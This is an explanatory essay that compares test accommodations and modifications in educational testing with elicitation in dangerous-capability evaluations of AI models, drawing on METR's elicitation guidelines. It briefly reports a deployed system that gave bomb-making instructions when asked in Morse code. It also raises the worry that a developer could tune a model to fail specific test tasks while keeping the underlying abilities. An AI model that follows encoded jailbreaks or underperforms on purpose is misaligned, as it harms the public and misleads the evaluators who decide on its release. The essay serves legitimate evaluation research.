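# Accommodation and modification in testing, and when elicitation changes what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

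## What a test measures, and two ways of changing it

In educational and psychological testing, an accommodation changes a test to remove a barrier unrelated to what the test measures, while a modification changes what the test measures. Scores from an accommodated test can be compared with ordinary scores, but scores from a modified test may mean something else.

People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar problem. Before a company releases a new model, evaluators may check whether it could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The result depends heavily on how they word the instructions, whether the model can run code or search the web, how long it may work, and whether it has had extra training for the task. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a success, and it is then unclear how much of the success is due to the model and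 how much to the help.

### Constructs, target skills and access skills

Test designers call what they want to measure the construct. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main professional guidance on testing in the United States, define it as the "concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure" (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*). A construct is always broader than the test itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report that score because they take it as a sign of something general, such as reasoning ability, and few care about the 500 questions themselves. Validity is the soundness of that inference from the score to the general ability.

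Doing well on a test takes two kinds of skill. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, illustrates them with an exam in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. The exam should measure, among other things, whether students can calculate the standard error of measurement, which indicates how far a test score is likely to stray from a person's true level. For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.91, the answer is 10 × √(1 − 0.91) = 3. Doing this calculation is a target skill, meaning one the exam is meant to measure. But a student also has to see and read the question, stay attentive for the whole exam, and fill in a small circle on the answer sheet without going over the edge. These are access skills, which students need to take the test but which it is not meant to measure. A student with a hand tremor may know that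 the answer is 3 but lose the mark because they can't fill in the circle properly.

If that happens often, the scores contain construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences caused by something other than the construct. It can raise scores as well as lower them. The Stanford chapter lists several sources of it in AI tests. A model's answers can change with the formatting of a question, and many models favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list. The chapter also describes a hypothetical coding test with items copied from a popular tutorial site, so that the top scores go to models that trained on the site and memorised the solutions.

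Lovett's rule is that accommodations should make up for weak access skills and never for weak target skills. Someone could fill in the circles while the student with the tremor dictates. A card with the formula would raise the student's mark too, but the exam would then measure little beyond arithmetic. But the rule is only as clear as the list of target skills. Lovett counts recalling information under time pressure as an access skill on this exam, and an instructor who thinks quick recall is part of knowing the subject would disagree. NCIEA's *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use of Test Accommodations* also finds in the research literature that the accommodations a test can allow depend in large part on its construct.

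### The definitions in the *Standards*

AERA, APA and NCME, the American professional associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish the *Standards*. The 2014 edition, free to read in their *Open Access files*, defines accommodations as "adjustments that do not alter the assessed construct". Accommodations may affect how the test looks, where and when people take it, or how they respond. Under the definition, as Rodriguez and Thurlow quote it, accommodated scores should also be "sufficiently comparable to unaccommodated scores that they can be aggregated together". A school that averages its pupils' marks should therefore be able to include accommodated marks without adding a note to explain them.

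Camara and colleagues' *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the briefing that introduced the new edition, describes a modification as a change in the construct a test is meant to measure, and says the results may then not be comparable with those of the original test. It also says that either an accommodation or a modification may be needed to test people with disabilities or limited English fairly. A modified test can be a good test of something else, as long as nobody reports its scores as if they came from the original.

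The National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) separates comparability into two questions. The first is whether the two versions of the test measure the same construct. The second is whether, if they do, they are equally difficult and equally precise. A change can preserve the construct but alter the difficulty or precision. A shortened exam, for example, might cover the same subject but have too few questions to be as precise as the original.

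*Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments* proposes using evidence about reliability and validity to decide whether a change is an accommodation or a modification. It questions the simpler rule that changing the conditions of a test is an accommodation and changing the test itself is a modification. Lovett's own definition of accommodations, as changes to the administration that leave the content alone, is close to that simpler rule. Relying on evidence seems right, since extra time is a change to the conditions and can still alter what a test of speed measures. But it means nobody can label a change with confidence until someone has collected the evidence. Lovett accepts the distinction in theory but finds that in practice people often do not know whether scores have stayed comparable, so he uses "accommodation" for both kinds of change.

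A school can also change the student, by teaching the missing skill or treating the condition behind it. Lovett calls this an intervention, as distinct from an accommodation. AI evaluators tend to conflate this third option with the other two. Giving a model extra training before a test changes the test taker, but rewording a prompt does not.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations and elicitation

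A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the ability to act autonomously. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards, often through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often rest on the premise that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it.

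That premise holds only if the test gave the model a proper chance to show what it can do. Getting a model to do so is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several methods, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Another is to give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it act in steps, call tools and manage its memory. With a scaffold, a language model that would otherwise only take in and return text can try a command, read the error message and try again. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more compute would have.

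With gains of that size possible, a test with poor elicitation can miss a capability altogether. The institute calls avoiding such underestimates a key priority. A falsely high score may delay a useful product or lead a company to add unnecessary safeguards, but a falsely low one may lead to the release of a dangerous model to millions of people, some of whom will try harder than the evaluators did to draw out the capability. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

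The incentives are also the reverse of those in schools. A student wants a high mark, so examiners worry about giving too much help. A developer that wants to release a model has reason to be content with a low score on a test of bomb-making, so the natural worry is that the model will get too little help.

Giving a model too much help is also an error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluators can misjudge a model by leaving its abilities hidden under default settings or by fitting their elicitation too closely to the test. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

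### Why a higher score does not reveal what changed

Suppose that to pass a task, a model must find a security flaw in a program and report it in a format that the test software accepts. Finding the flaw is the target skill, and the model succeeds at it with probability 0.6. Using the format is an access skill, and the model succeeds at that with probability 0.5, whether or not it has found the flaw. Its success rate on the task is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

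An evaluator notices the formatting errors and repairs the software so that any readable answer counts. The access probability rises to 1 and the success rate to 0.6. The repair is an accommodation, and the score now equals the target skill.

Another evaluator makes the same repair and adds a hint about which part of the program contains the flaw. The success rate is then 0.9. Finding the flaw is part of what the test measures, so the hint is a modification, and the score overstates what the model can do alone.

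The labels are easy to apply here because the example supplies the hidden probabilities. Real evaluators see only the scores, say 0.3 before the help and 0.9 after it, and at least two explanations fit those scores. The model might have been able to find the flaw nine times in ten all along but got the format right only one time in three, since 0.9 × 1/3 is 0.3. In that case the hint added nothing and the whole rise came from removing a barrier. Alternatively, the format might never have been a problem, and the hint raised the target skill from 0.3 to 0.9. The size of the rise doesn't show which explanation is correct, because removing a severe barrier can raise the score as much as a generous hint can.

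To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to measure the parts. They could give the model a trivially easy task in the same format, where nearly every failure would be a failure of access. Or they could give the hint to a model known to be unable to find such flaws and see how often it passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) provides a formula that makes use of this second comparison. Let q1 be the rate at which a test procedure produces a success from a model that has the capability, and q0 the rate for a model that lacks it. After n independent failures, the evidence is

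((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

and the closer this ratio is to zero, the more strongly the failures count against the capability.

Applying the formula to the flaw-finding task gives the slightly surprising result that the hint, a modification, makes successes much weaker evidence but leaves failures as informative as they were after the accommodation. Suppose a capable model finds the flaw with probability 0.6 and an incapable one never finds it unaided. With the format barrier in place, q1 is 0.3 and q0 is 0, so five failures give a ratio of 0.7^5, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence. Removing the barrier raises q1 to 0.6, and the ratio falls to 0.4^5, or about 0.01. Suppose we then add a hint that is enough on its own three times in four. The capable model succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, as before, but the incapable one now succeeds with probability 0.75, so a success is very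 weak evidence of which model is being tested. Five failures still give a ratio of about 0.01, since (0.1/0.25)^5 = 0.4^5.

This partly justifies evaluators who prefer to help too much. A failure is reassuring when the model had every advantage, although a success under the same conditions still has to be explained. The weak point in the arithmetic is its assumption that the five attempts are independent. A model that always makes the same formatting mistake will fail all five times for the same reason, so the extra attempts add no information. Evaluators also need a value for q1, which requires trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability.

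One proposed shortcut is to take the help away and see how performance changes. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), on how to test for general intelligence in machines, compares a system's results with its full scaffold to its results with the scaffold degraded or removed. It calls the scaffold "compensatory" if performance holds up and "contorted" if performance collapses. By this measure, a system that scores 90% with contorted scaffolds and 45% without them has shown 45% capability and 45 points of dependence on the scaffold. The distinction resembles the one between accommodation and modification, but it gives the wrong answer when the scaffold was removing a barrier. The flaw-finding model in the example drops from 0.6 to 0.3 when the format problem returns, but it is no worse at finding flaws. Likewise, a student with a tremor doesn't know less psychometrics without a scribe.

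### Three constructs behind one capability score

Published guidance on AI evaluation does not seem to use the words "accommodation" or "modification". Calling a tool or a longer time limit an accommodation is therefore an interpretation by analogy with human testing, rather than the evaluators' own description.

The underlying idea is more familiar to them. The International Network's guidance tells evaluators to define a "measurement construct" before they start, and to measure its components separately where one might distort another. For comparability, it says evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. The guidance mostly leaves the testing of agents (models that use tools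 over many steps) to other documents, but the choice of construct causes the most trouble in those tests. A dangerous-capability score can be interpreted as measuring at least three things.

One is the model as supplied, meaning what it does with the settings and tools it comes with. This is the natural construct for comparing two models, but it is hard to pin down. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a result depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might cause harm with a model, with what resources, and how) and the sampling of attempts. Changing any of the last four changes the result without changing the model. Elicitation through extra training is an exception, since it does change the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) similarly objects that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold lets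 it do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

Another possible construct is what a specified actor could get from the model. The actor might be a lone criminal with an ordinary subscription or a state agency with stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that ties elicitation effort to the actors in its threat models.

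The score may also describe a whole deployed system, meaning the model together with the scaffold, tools, filters and instructions its operator has added. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that systems built around the same model may differ substantially in how they deal with users. It proposes to show this by holding the model fixed and varying what surrounds it, from a plain chatbot that answers at once to one that first asks what the user means. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend, but its reasoning also applies to capability. For example, a model with a command line is a different system from the same model without one, and can do more damage.

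Whether a change is an accommodation or a modification depends on which of the three the score is meant to describe. Suppose a developer supplies a model as a text-only chatbot, and an evaluator connects it to a command line before testing whether it can break into a server. If the score is meant to describe the model as supplied, this is a modification, because the tool does work that the model would otherwise have to do by reasoning alone. If the score is meant to show what a competent criminal could get from the model, it is an accommodation, because such a person could connect a command line in an afternoon and would not be held back by its absence. If the score is meant to describe the chatbot the public uses, the command line is again a modification, because nobody offers the chatbot with one. If the developer later adds a command line to the chatbot, an evaluator testing the deployed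 system would change what the test measures by leaving it out.

Whether extra training changes what an evaluation measures depends on which actor the evaluation is concerned with. A thief who has the weights can retrain the model, so an evaluator who does the same may only be removing an obstacle that the thief would also remove. A subscriber who can only type into a chat window cannot retrain it, so a score obtained after retraining describes a model that the subscriber cannot access.

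## Extra time and reading aloud in human tests

Extra time seems to be the accommodation that schools and licensing boards grant most often. It is hard to classify because a time limit may be only a convenience on one test but part of what another test measures. Reading the questions aloud poses a similar problem. It removes a barrier on a mathematics test, but on a reading test it may do the reading that the student is being tested on.

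### Phillips's five questions

In 1994 S. E. Phillips proposed five questions to ask before departing from a test's standard conditions. Lovett updated them and applied them to a student who wants extra time on a certification test for a health profession.

The first is whether extra time would change the test's psychometric properties. These include its reliability, how well its scores predict success elsewhere, and its factor structure, meaning the number of separate abilities needed to explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. A licensing board would look for studies that compare scores with and without extra time, on its own test or a similar one. Sireci (2004), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating NAEP Reading Tests*, describes one such study of a school reading test. Under the standard time limit, two factors fitted the answers of all groups. With extra time, the second factor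 disappeared for students without disabilities but remained for students with learning disabilities. This would be expected if the second factor was speed and only the students without disabilities now had all the time they needed. However, each group had fewer than 100 students, so this is weak evidence at most.

The board then has to ask whether extra time would compromise measurement of a target skill. Lovett advises consulting content experts and the people who use the scores about whether speed is part of the construct. They may well disagree. A nurse who takes several minutes to work out a dose may be competent in a clinic but dangerous in an emergency department, and the same licence may cover both jobs. Research on scores can't settle whether speed should count, because that is a decision about what the licence should mean. Lovett also points out that a score earned with an accommodation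 may not predict performance in settings without it.

Phillips's third question is whether people without disabilities would gain from the same help. Rodriguez and Thurlow explain that in the original version, a "yes" suggested that the accommodation might not be defensible. Lovett is less strict, saying that if everyone gains, the board should go back to the question about target skills or consider giving everyone the extra time.

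The board would next ask whether the student could adapt to the standard conditions, and would review the student's documents for evidence that extra time is a need and not just a preference. Many students who receive extra time in schools do not use it. Researchers at Teachers College, Columbia University, studied the 2017 eighth-grade mathematics test in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which surveys achievement in American schools. They found that only about 28% of the students with disabilities who had been granted extra time used any of it, and that most of those who did earned no additional points during it. However, students who thought the test was unimportant were less likely to use the time, and few people consider an exam unimportant when it decides whether they can practise.

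The last question is whether the decision process is reliable and valid. The board would check its rules for documenting a disability and how its reviewers apply them. The evidence from schools is discouraging. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, describes a study of about 1,200 students in which teachers could not predict who would benefit from hearing a test read aloud. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of students with disabilities who are assigned accommodations ranges from 0.7% to 89.9%, depending on state, grade and subject. Income seems to matter too. Lovett cites newspaper figures from 2019 that put the share of students with a formal accommodation plan at 5.8% in schools in the top 1% by income and 1.5% in the bottom 1%.

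*Some Thoughts and Considerations on Accommodations in Testing*, a journal editorial, reports finding no empirical research on how well criteria such as Phillips's serve fairness and validity.

### Who gains from the help

Most of the research addresses the third question and has produced two versions of a hypothesis. In the strict version, a proper accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and does not change other students' scores. A large-print booklet, for instance, should not help a student who can already read the ordinary one. In the weaker version, everyone may gain, as long as the students who need the help gain more.

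Researchers use the names for these two versions in opposite ways. Rodriguez and Thurlow call the strict version the differential-boost hypothesis and credit it to Fuchs and colleagues (2000). They write that the weaker version, the interaction hypothesis of Sireci and colleagues (2005), replaced it. But Sireci and colleagues use "interaction hypothesis" for the strict version and "differential boost" for the weaker one. Both versions predict a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the help depends on who receives it.

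Suppose researchers test students with and without disabilities, both with and without extra time, and get one of these two sets of average scores out of 100:

| Result | Students | Standard time | Extra time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | With disabilities | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Unequal gains | Without disabilities | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Equal gains | With disabilities | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Equal gains | Without disabilities | 80 | 95 | 15 |

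If the gains are 15 and 2 points, the interaction is 15 − 2 = 13 points. This supports the weaker version and comes close to supporting the strict one, since the two-point gain could easily be chance. If the gains are equal, the interaction is zero and neither version holds.

The difference matters when only students with disabilities receive extra time, as is usually the case. They then score 65 and the other students score 80, a gap of 15 points whether or not the gains are equal. If everyone had extra time, the gap would be 17 points with unequal gains and 30 with equal gains. Restricting extra time therefore barely distorts the comparison if gains are unequal, but halves the gap if they are equal.

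AI evaluators could copy this design. In the flaw-finding example, repairing the format check would not raise the score of a model that already formats its reports correctly, but a hint about the flaw's location would probably raise that model's score too.

Fuchs and colleagues turned the comparison into a rule for individual students. They measured how much students without disabilities gained from an accommodation and set a threshold at the average gain plus one standard deviation. A student with a learning disability qualified for the accommodation only by gaining more than that. If students without disabilities gain 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 6, the threshold is 8 points, ignoring a statistical correction the researchers also applied. By this standard, teachers had recommended accommodations for too many students.

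Even a large interaction doesn't show that the scores are valid. The National Research Council's *Available Research on the Effects of Accommodations on Validity* (2004), a chapter of *Keeping Score for All*, gives the example of a spelling test on which students may ask for a dictionary. Suppose the dictionary raises the scores of students still learning English but not those of native speakers, perhaps because the native speakers don't bother to look words up or are already close to full marks. This is the pattern that the strict version requires, but the test no longer measures spelling.

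### The 2003 review and later evidence

The National Research Council commissioned the 2003 review by Sireci and colleagues. They found more than 150 papers on accommodations, but only 38 studies that analysed test data, including 21 experiments that randomly assigned students to conditions. They concluded that the strict version of the hypothesis was "on shaky ground", because students without disabilities usually benefited too, particularly from extra time. In most of the relevant studies all groups gained, but the students for whom the help was intended generally gained more, so Sireci and colleagues proposed the weaker version.

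Their table of 14 experiments on students with disabilities shows more mixed results than that summary. It lists six as supporting the hypothesis, two as partly supporting it and six as not supporting it. Four of those last six showed no gain from the accommodation.

Several studies of extra time have serious flaws. An early one, by Runyan in 1991, compared 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without, and found that only those with disabilities gained significantly from unlimited time. But the design favoured that result, because anyone who had finished within the standard 20 minutes could not gain. Zuriff reviewed this study and four unpublished ones, and found that students with learning disabilities scored higher with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, while other students did so in half of them. Most of those comparisons used a reading test that seems to reward speed,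 on which anybody should do better with more time.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually by expressing each gain in standard deviations. Sireci and colleagues report on a 1999 meta-analysis of 20 studies by Chiu and Pearson. Across all accommodations, students with disabilities gained 0.16 standard deviations and other students gained 0.06. For extra time alone, the gains were 0.37 and 0.30. On a test with a standard deviation of 10, those gains are 3.7 and 3.0 points, much closer to the equal gains in the table than to the unequal ones.

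Vanchu-Orosco (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, pooled 34 studies and found average gains of 0.30 for students with disabilities and 0.17 for others. Vanchu-Orosco takes this as support for differential boost. It supports the weaker version but again contradicts the strict one, because a gain of 0.17 is clearly different from zero. Changes to timing and scheduling raised the scores of students with disabilities by 0.47, compared with 0.22 for changes to how the test was presented. The characteristics of the test explained 35% of the variation in gains between studies, and the accommodation variable only 7%. This is some reason to doubt that anyone can classify extra time, or any other change, without considering which test it is for.

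More recent findings are mixed. The National Center on Educational Outcomes' *Accommodations Toolkit* covers 26 studies of extra time, of which 11 found a positive effect and the rest found mixed effects or none. In *Universal by Design*, Ogut, Yin and colleagues used computer records of NAEP tests and found that students with disabilities who used extra time did better. They adjusted statistically for differences between students, but the students decided for themselves whether to use the time, so part of the association may reflect persistence. The Teachers College finding that most users gained nothing during the extra period is another reason for caution, though knowing that more time is available might also help a student work calmly before the standard limit.

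The evidence is weaker still for students who are learning English. In *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez reviewed state practice and pooled the available experiments. Rodriguez and Thurlow summarise the result as a general lack of evidence that the usual accommodations work, most of which were borrowed from tests for people with disabilities.

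The comparison needed to test the hypothesis is also becoming rare. NCEO counted 13 studies of school accommodations published in 2024. Most dealt with perceptions and preferences, and only three compared the scores of students with and without disabilities.

### College grades as an outside check

Researchers cannot tell from gains alone which score is more accurate. They need a measure from outside the test, and for university admissions tests they can use later grades. They first fit an equation that predicts college grades from test scores, using students who sat the test under standard conditions. They then apply it to students who had an accommodation. If those students earn lower grades than predicted, their test scores may have been too high.

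A four-year research programme in the 1980s compared scores from accommodated and ordinary versions of the SAT and of the GRE, which is used in graduate admissions. According to the National Research Council, scores from most accommodated tests were roughly comparable with ordinary ones. The main exception was extra time. Some students had up to 12 hours for an SAT that normally took about three. Those with learning disabilities later earned lower college grades than their scores predicted, and the shortfall was larger for students who had received more time. Their high-school grades, though, predicted their college grades well. The researchers concluded that very generous time limits could do more than compensate for the disability. Later analyses of the SAT had similar findings.

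This is the best evidence that extra time can turn from an accommodation into a modification as the amount increases. It isn't conclusive, because barriers in college, such as a lack of support for slow readers, may lower a student's grades. If the same barriers had lowered the student's high-school grades, the two sets of grades would agree and the SAT score would look inflated even if it were accurate. The link with the amount of extra time is some evidence against this explanation, but the students given the most time may also have had the most severe difficulties.

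Sireci and colleagues raise further doubts, noting that the researchers could not match students by the courses they took, that the overprediction did not hold for women in one of the main studies, and that many individual students did better than predicted. They call this kind of research irrelevant to their own question of how accommodations affect performance. The National Research Council takes nearly the opposite view, that validity cannot be evaluated by studying score gains and that outside measures are essential. The Council seems right about the need for outside measures, though it admits that schools have few good ones. Teachers' ratings and classroom marks are not very reliable, so a weak relationship between them and test scores may mean only that the ratings or marks are poor.

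Scores from students who took the SAT twice provide another rough check. Students with learning disabilities who had standard time at first and extra time later improved by 38.1 points in mathematics and 44.6 in the verbal section. Students without disabilities who had standard time on both occasions improved by 11.8 and 12.9. Subtracting these ordinary gains leaves about 26 points in mathematics and 32 in the verbal section. A separate study estimated that 50% more time would raise the scores of students without disabilities by about 20 points in mathematics and 10 in the verbal section. So extra time seems to help students with learning disabilities considerably more than other students in the verbal section, but only slightly more in mathematics. These comparisons are only approximate, because the numbers come from different studies and from students who chose to retake the test.

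### Reading aloud on a mathematics test and on a reading test

On most mathematics tests, reading is an access skill. If reading the questions aloud only removes a barrier, it should help weak readers most, and its benefit should be largest on questions with a lot of text.

Weston found both patterns in a 2002 experiment that Sireci and colleagues describe. Weston gave 119 fourth-grade students two matching mathematics tests, one of them read aloud. Reading aloud raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations for students with learning disabilities and 0.31 for other students. Better readers gained less, and reading aloud helped more with word problems than with plain calculations. These last two results are stronger evidence than the difference between the groups, because they show that students gained more where reading was a barrier. Weston also compared the scores with teachers' ratings of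 each student's mathematics and found slight evidence that the read-aloud scores were more accurate.

Another experiment, by Tindal and colleagues in 1998, almost fully supported the strict version. Students with disabilities gained 0.76 standard deviations when they heard the mathematics test read aloud, and other students gained nothing. But in the large study where teachers could not predict who would benefit, students in both groups did better in most comparisons when they read the test themselves. Reading aloud doesn't always help, even when it does not change the construct being measured. Listening at someone else's pace may hinder students who read well, and a test read aloud badly can hinder anyone.

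Sireci warns that reading a test of reading comprehension aloud is likely to turn it into a test of listening comprehension, and he concludes that testers should not combine read-aloud scores with ordinary ones. Reading and listening comprehension are related, but some people who easily follow a story when they hear it cannot read it.

Few experiments have covered reading tests, and their results are inconsistent. In one, 79 eighth-graders took a reading test with and without an audio recording, and neither group scored higher with it. In another, reading a set of tests aloud, including a reading test, raised scores for students with and without a reading disability. Students with a reading disability gained about 0.75 standard deviations and those without gained about 0.50, but the difference was not statistically significant.

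In 2000, Kosciolek and Ysseldyke gave a reading test to only 31 children, with and without a tape of it being read aloud. With the tape, scores rose from 661.4 to 691.6 (0.56 standard deviations) for children in special education and from 744.6 to 749.8 (0.10 standard deviations) for the others. The table in the 2003 review lists this as no gain, presumably because the larger difference just missed statistical significance. Figures like these would be good evidence for an accommodation on a mathematics test, but on a reading test they are what one would expect if the tape spared children who found reading hard from having to read. Telling these situations apart requires a definition of the construct being tested, because the scores look the same in both.

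That definition can be quite fine-grained. Sireci quotes two researchers who say that reading a test aloud changes the construct when the test is meant to measure decoding, the skill of turning print into words. A test meant to show only whether students can follow an argument might allow it. An unpublished 1997 study, however, found the same factor structure on a reading and language test whether or not someone read it aloud, and its researchers took this as a sign that the construct had not changed. But the factor structure can stay the same even when reading aloud makes the test much easier for one group.

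Who does the reading also matters. In a study by Fuchs and colleagues, reading the passages aloud to an examiner helped students with learning disabilities but not the others, whereas extra time and large print helped both groups about equally. Because the students still had to decode every word, this change threatened the construct much less than a taped reading would. But it was also the only condition in which students took the test individually, which may account for part of the gain.

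### When everyone gains

A gain for everyone might show only that the standard test was badly designed. If a test is meant to measure reasoning but its time limit is too short for many able students to finish, extra time would raise scores throughout the class and make them more accurate. Sireci and colleagues make this point in defence of accommodations that fail the strict version. They say most of the tests they reviewed were not meant to measure speed, so the fault may lie in the time limits.

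Sireci's later paper replies that if speed isn't part of the construct, everyone should have the extra time, and it is unfair to give it only to students with a diagnosis. If speed is part of the construct, the higher scores are probably inflated. The objection is therefore a better argument for longer time limits than for giving extra time to a few students. In the example with equal gains, it supports comparing 65 with 95, but not 65 with 80.

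Some testing programmes have taken this route, including Massachusetts, which was already giving its state tests without time limits when the 2003 review appeared. The approach is part of universal design, which means building a test from the start so that as many people as possible can take it without special arrangements. Sireci and colleagues favoured universal design but noted that there was almost no research on its benefits at the time. Lovett warns that it can also make a test easier in ways it shouldn't.

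Sireci also suggests a statistical remedy. Testers could give extra time to a representative group of test takers, measure how much easier it makes the test, and adjust every extra-time score accordingly. This would remove the reason for marking such scores on reports. In the example with unequal gains, a simple subtraction would take off the 2 points that other students gain from extra time, lowering the 65 to 63. With equal gains, it would take off 15 points, lowering the 65 to 50. The student keeps only the gain beyond what other students would have received. The adjustment corrects for a change in difficulty but not for a change in the construct, so a reading test on tape would still measure listening after rescaling.

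### Classifying by evidence

Lovett treats whether accommodated scores remain comparable, to what degree, and how they differ as questions that always need empirical answers. A yes-or-no label therefore leaves out important detail. An extra half hour might leave the average accurate but make the highest scores too high, or it might distort scores on one exam but not on another.

In *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments*, Kettler and Dembitzer propose using evidence to decide whether a change to a test is an accommodation or a modification. Researchers usually look for differential boost, meaning that students with impairments gain more from the change than other students do. Kettler and Dembitzer doubt that this should remain the usual method, because a difference in gains is an indirect sign of better measurement. They would first compare reliability and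 validity directly, both between groups of test takers and between testing conditions.

Kettler and Dembitzer also object to grouping people by whether they have a disability, because people within each group differ so much. The average gain of 15 points in the example could come from half the students gaining 30 points and the other half gaining nothing. They would instead group people by measured impairments, such as slow reading, which are more likely to show who needs which accommodation. Sireci and colleagues similarly suspected that the benefits of reading aloud may have been hard to detect because researchers gave it to many students who didn't need it.

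Such studies need many test takers, and often there aren't enough. Sireci notes that the 1999 edition of the *Standards* already acknowledged that few people take any one accommodated version of a test and that the accommodations vary widely. An exam board that sees two or three candidates a year with the same impairment can't run the comparison, and has to rely on expert judgement about what its test is supposed to measure.

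## METR's rules for sorting a model's failures

Schools and licensing boards have written policies on accommodations. The closest equivalent in AI evaluation seems to be *Guidelines for Capability Elicitation*, published in March 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The guidelines set out which of a model's failures evaluators may correct before reporting a score and which they must leave alone. METR wrote them mainly for tests of autonomy, meaning how much a model can do on a computer by itself, but intended them to suit other capabilities too.

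METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a complete evaluation using them, or tested experimentally whether the different types of failure behave differently. The guidelines therefore rely on the judgement of experienced testers, as an exam board does when it has too few candidates to study.

METR wants the score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, not just what it does as supplied, because thieves, the developer's employees or ordinary users may do that work. METR also worries that a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying abilities. This is harder to get away with if evaluators try to draw those abilities out.

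### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

Evaluators need two sets of tasks, a development set for trying out improvements and a test set for the final score. They begin with basic elicitation, which includes training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it a command line and a way to keep track of long tasks. Then they read the remaining failures and sort them into three classes.

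| Class | How to recognise it | METR's examples | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it, and the same fix works on almost any other task | Truncated instructions; ethical refusals | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | Mistaken reasoning about a tricky technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
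| Tradeoff | A fix is easy for one task but may not suit others | A browser tool that misreads some websites | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them | Leave it as a failure, unless the evaluators chose to treat it as spurious |

When a bug in the scaffold truncates the instructions, the model fails a task that it never saw in full. Refusals are spurious because a little extra training is likely to remove them. What METR calls laziness, where the model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it, is also spurious. METR adds three checks for failures like these, which come from a model's habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, evaluators should be able to train GPT-4 (a leading model at the time) to recognise it, and it should recur mostly in the same direction.

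The check on direction separates failures by whether the model always errs the same way. Suppose a model misjudges how much it can do with its token budget. If it always gives up early with plenty of budget left, the failure is spurious, because a line in the prompt could correct it. If it guesses too high on some tasks and too low on others, METR classes the failure as real, because the model lacks the judgement itself and no single line of advice would help.

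METR says a real failure can come from the model itself or from scaffolding or tools that aren't sophisticated enough, where better ones would take a lot of work to build. Real failures are therefore those that moderate effort can't fix, though a state agency with a year to spare might be able to fix them.

Tradeoffs are harder to handle. A model that checks every step for mistakes may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could hurt on another where one mistake ruins the result. Similarly, someone could write code to make the browser tool read one awkward website, but couldn't do this for all of them.

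Evaluators work on the development set until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important. On the test set, they repair only the spurious failures and any others they had already decided to patch. METR's step-by-step procedure lets them decide in advance to patch even real failures, which weakens the rule against repairing real failures. An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts and check that every run counted as a failure has an explanation that fits the rules.

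### Hints that would help on every task

METR treats a failure as spurious if the model failed because it lacked a fact or piece of advice that would help on practically any task, and its guidelines let evaluators put such information in the prompt. Examples include the current date, how the scaffold and tools work, and what language models tend to be good and bad at. The failure is real if the missing fact matters only for a particular task, so that no single text added to every prompt would make up for it.

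In the flaw-finding example, an explanation of the report format passes this test, because the model needs the format for every program it examines. A hint about where the flaw is fails. The formula card on Lovett's psychometrics exam would also fail, because it helps with only a few questions. So far, METR's test gives the same results as Lovett's rule that help should make up for access skills and never for target skills. It is also easier to apply, because evaluators don't first have to agree on a list of target skills.

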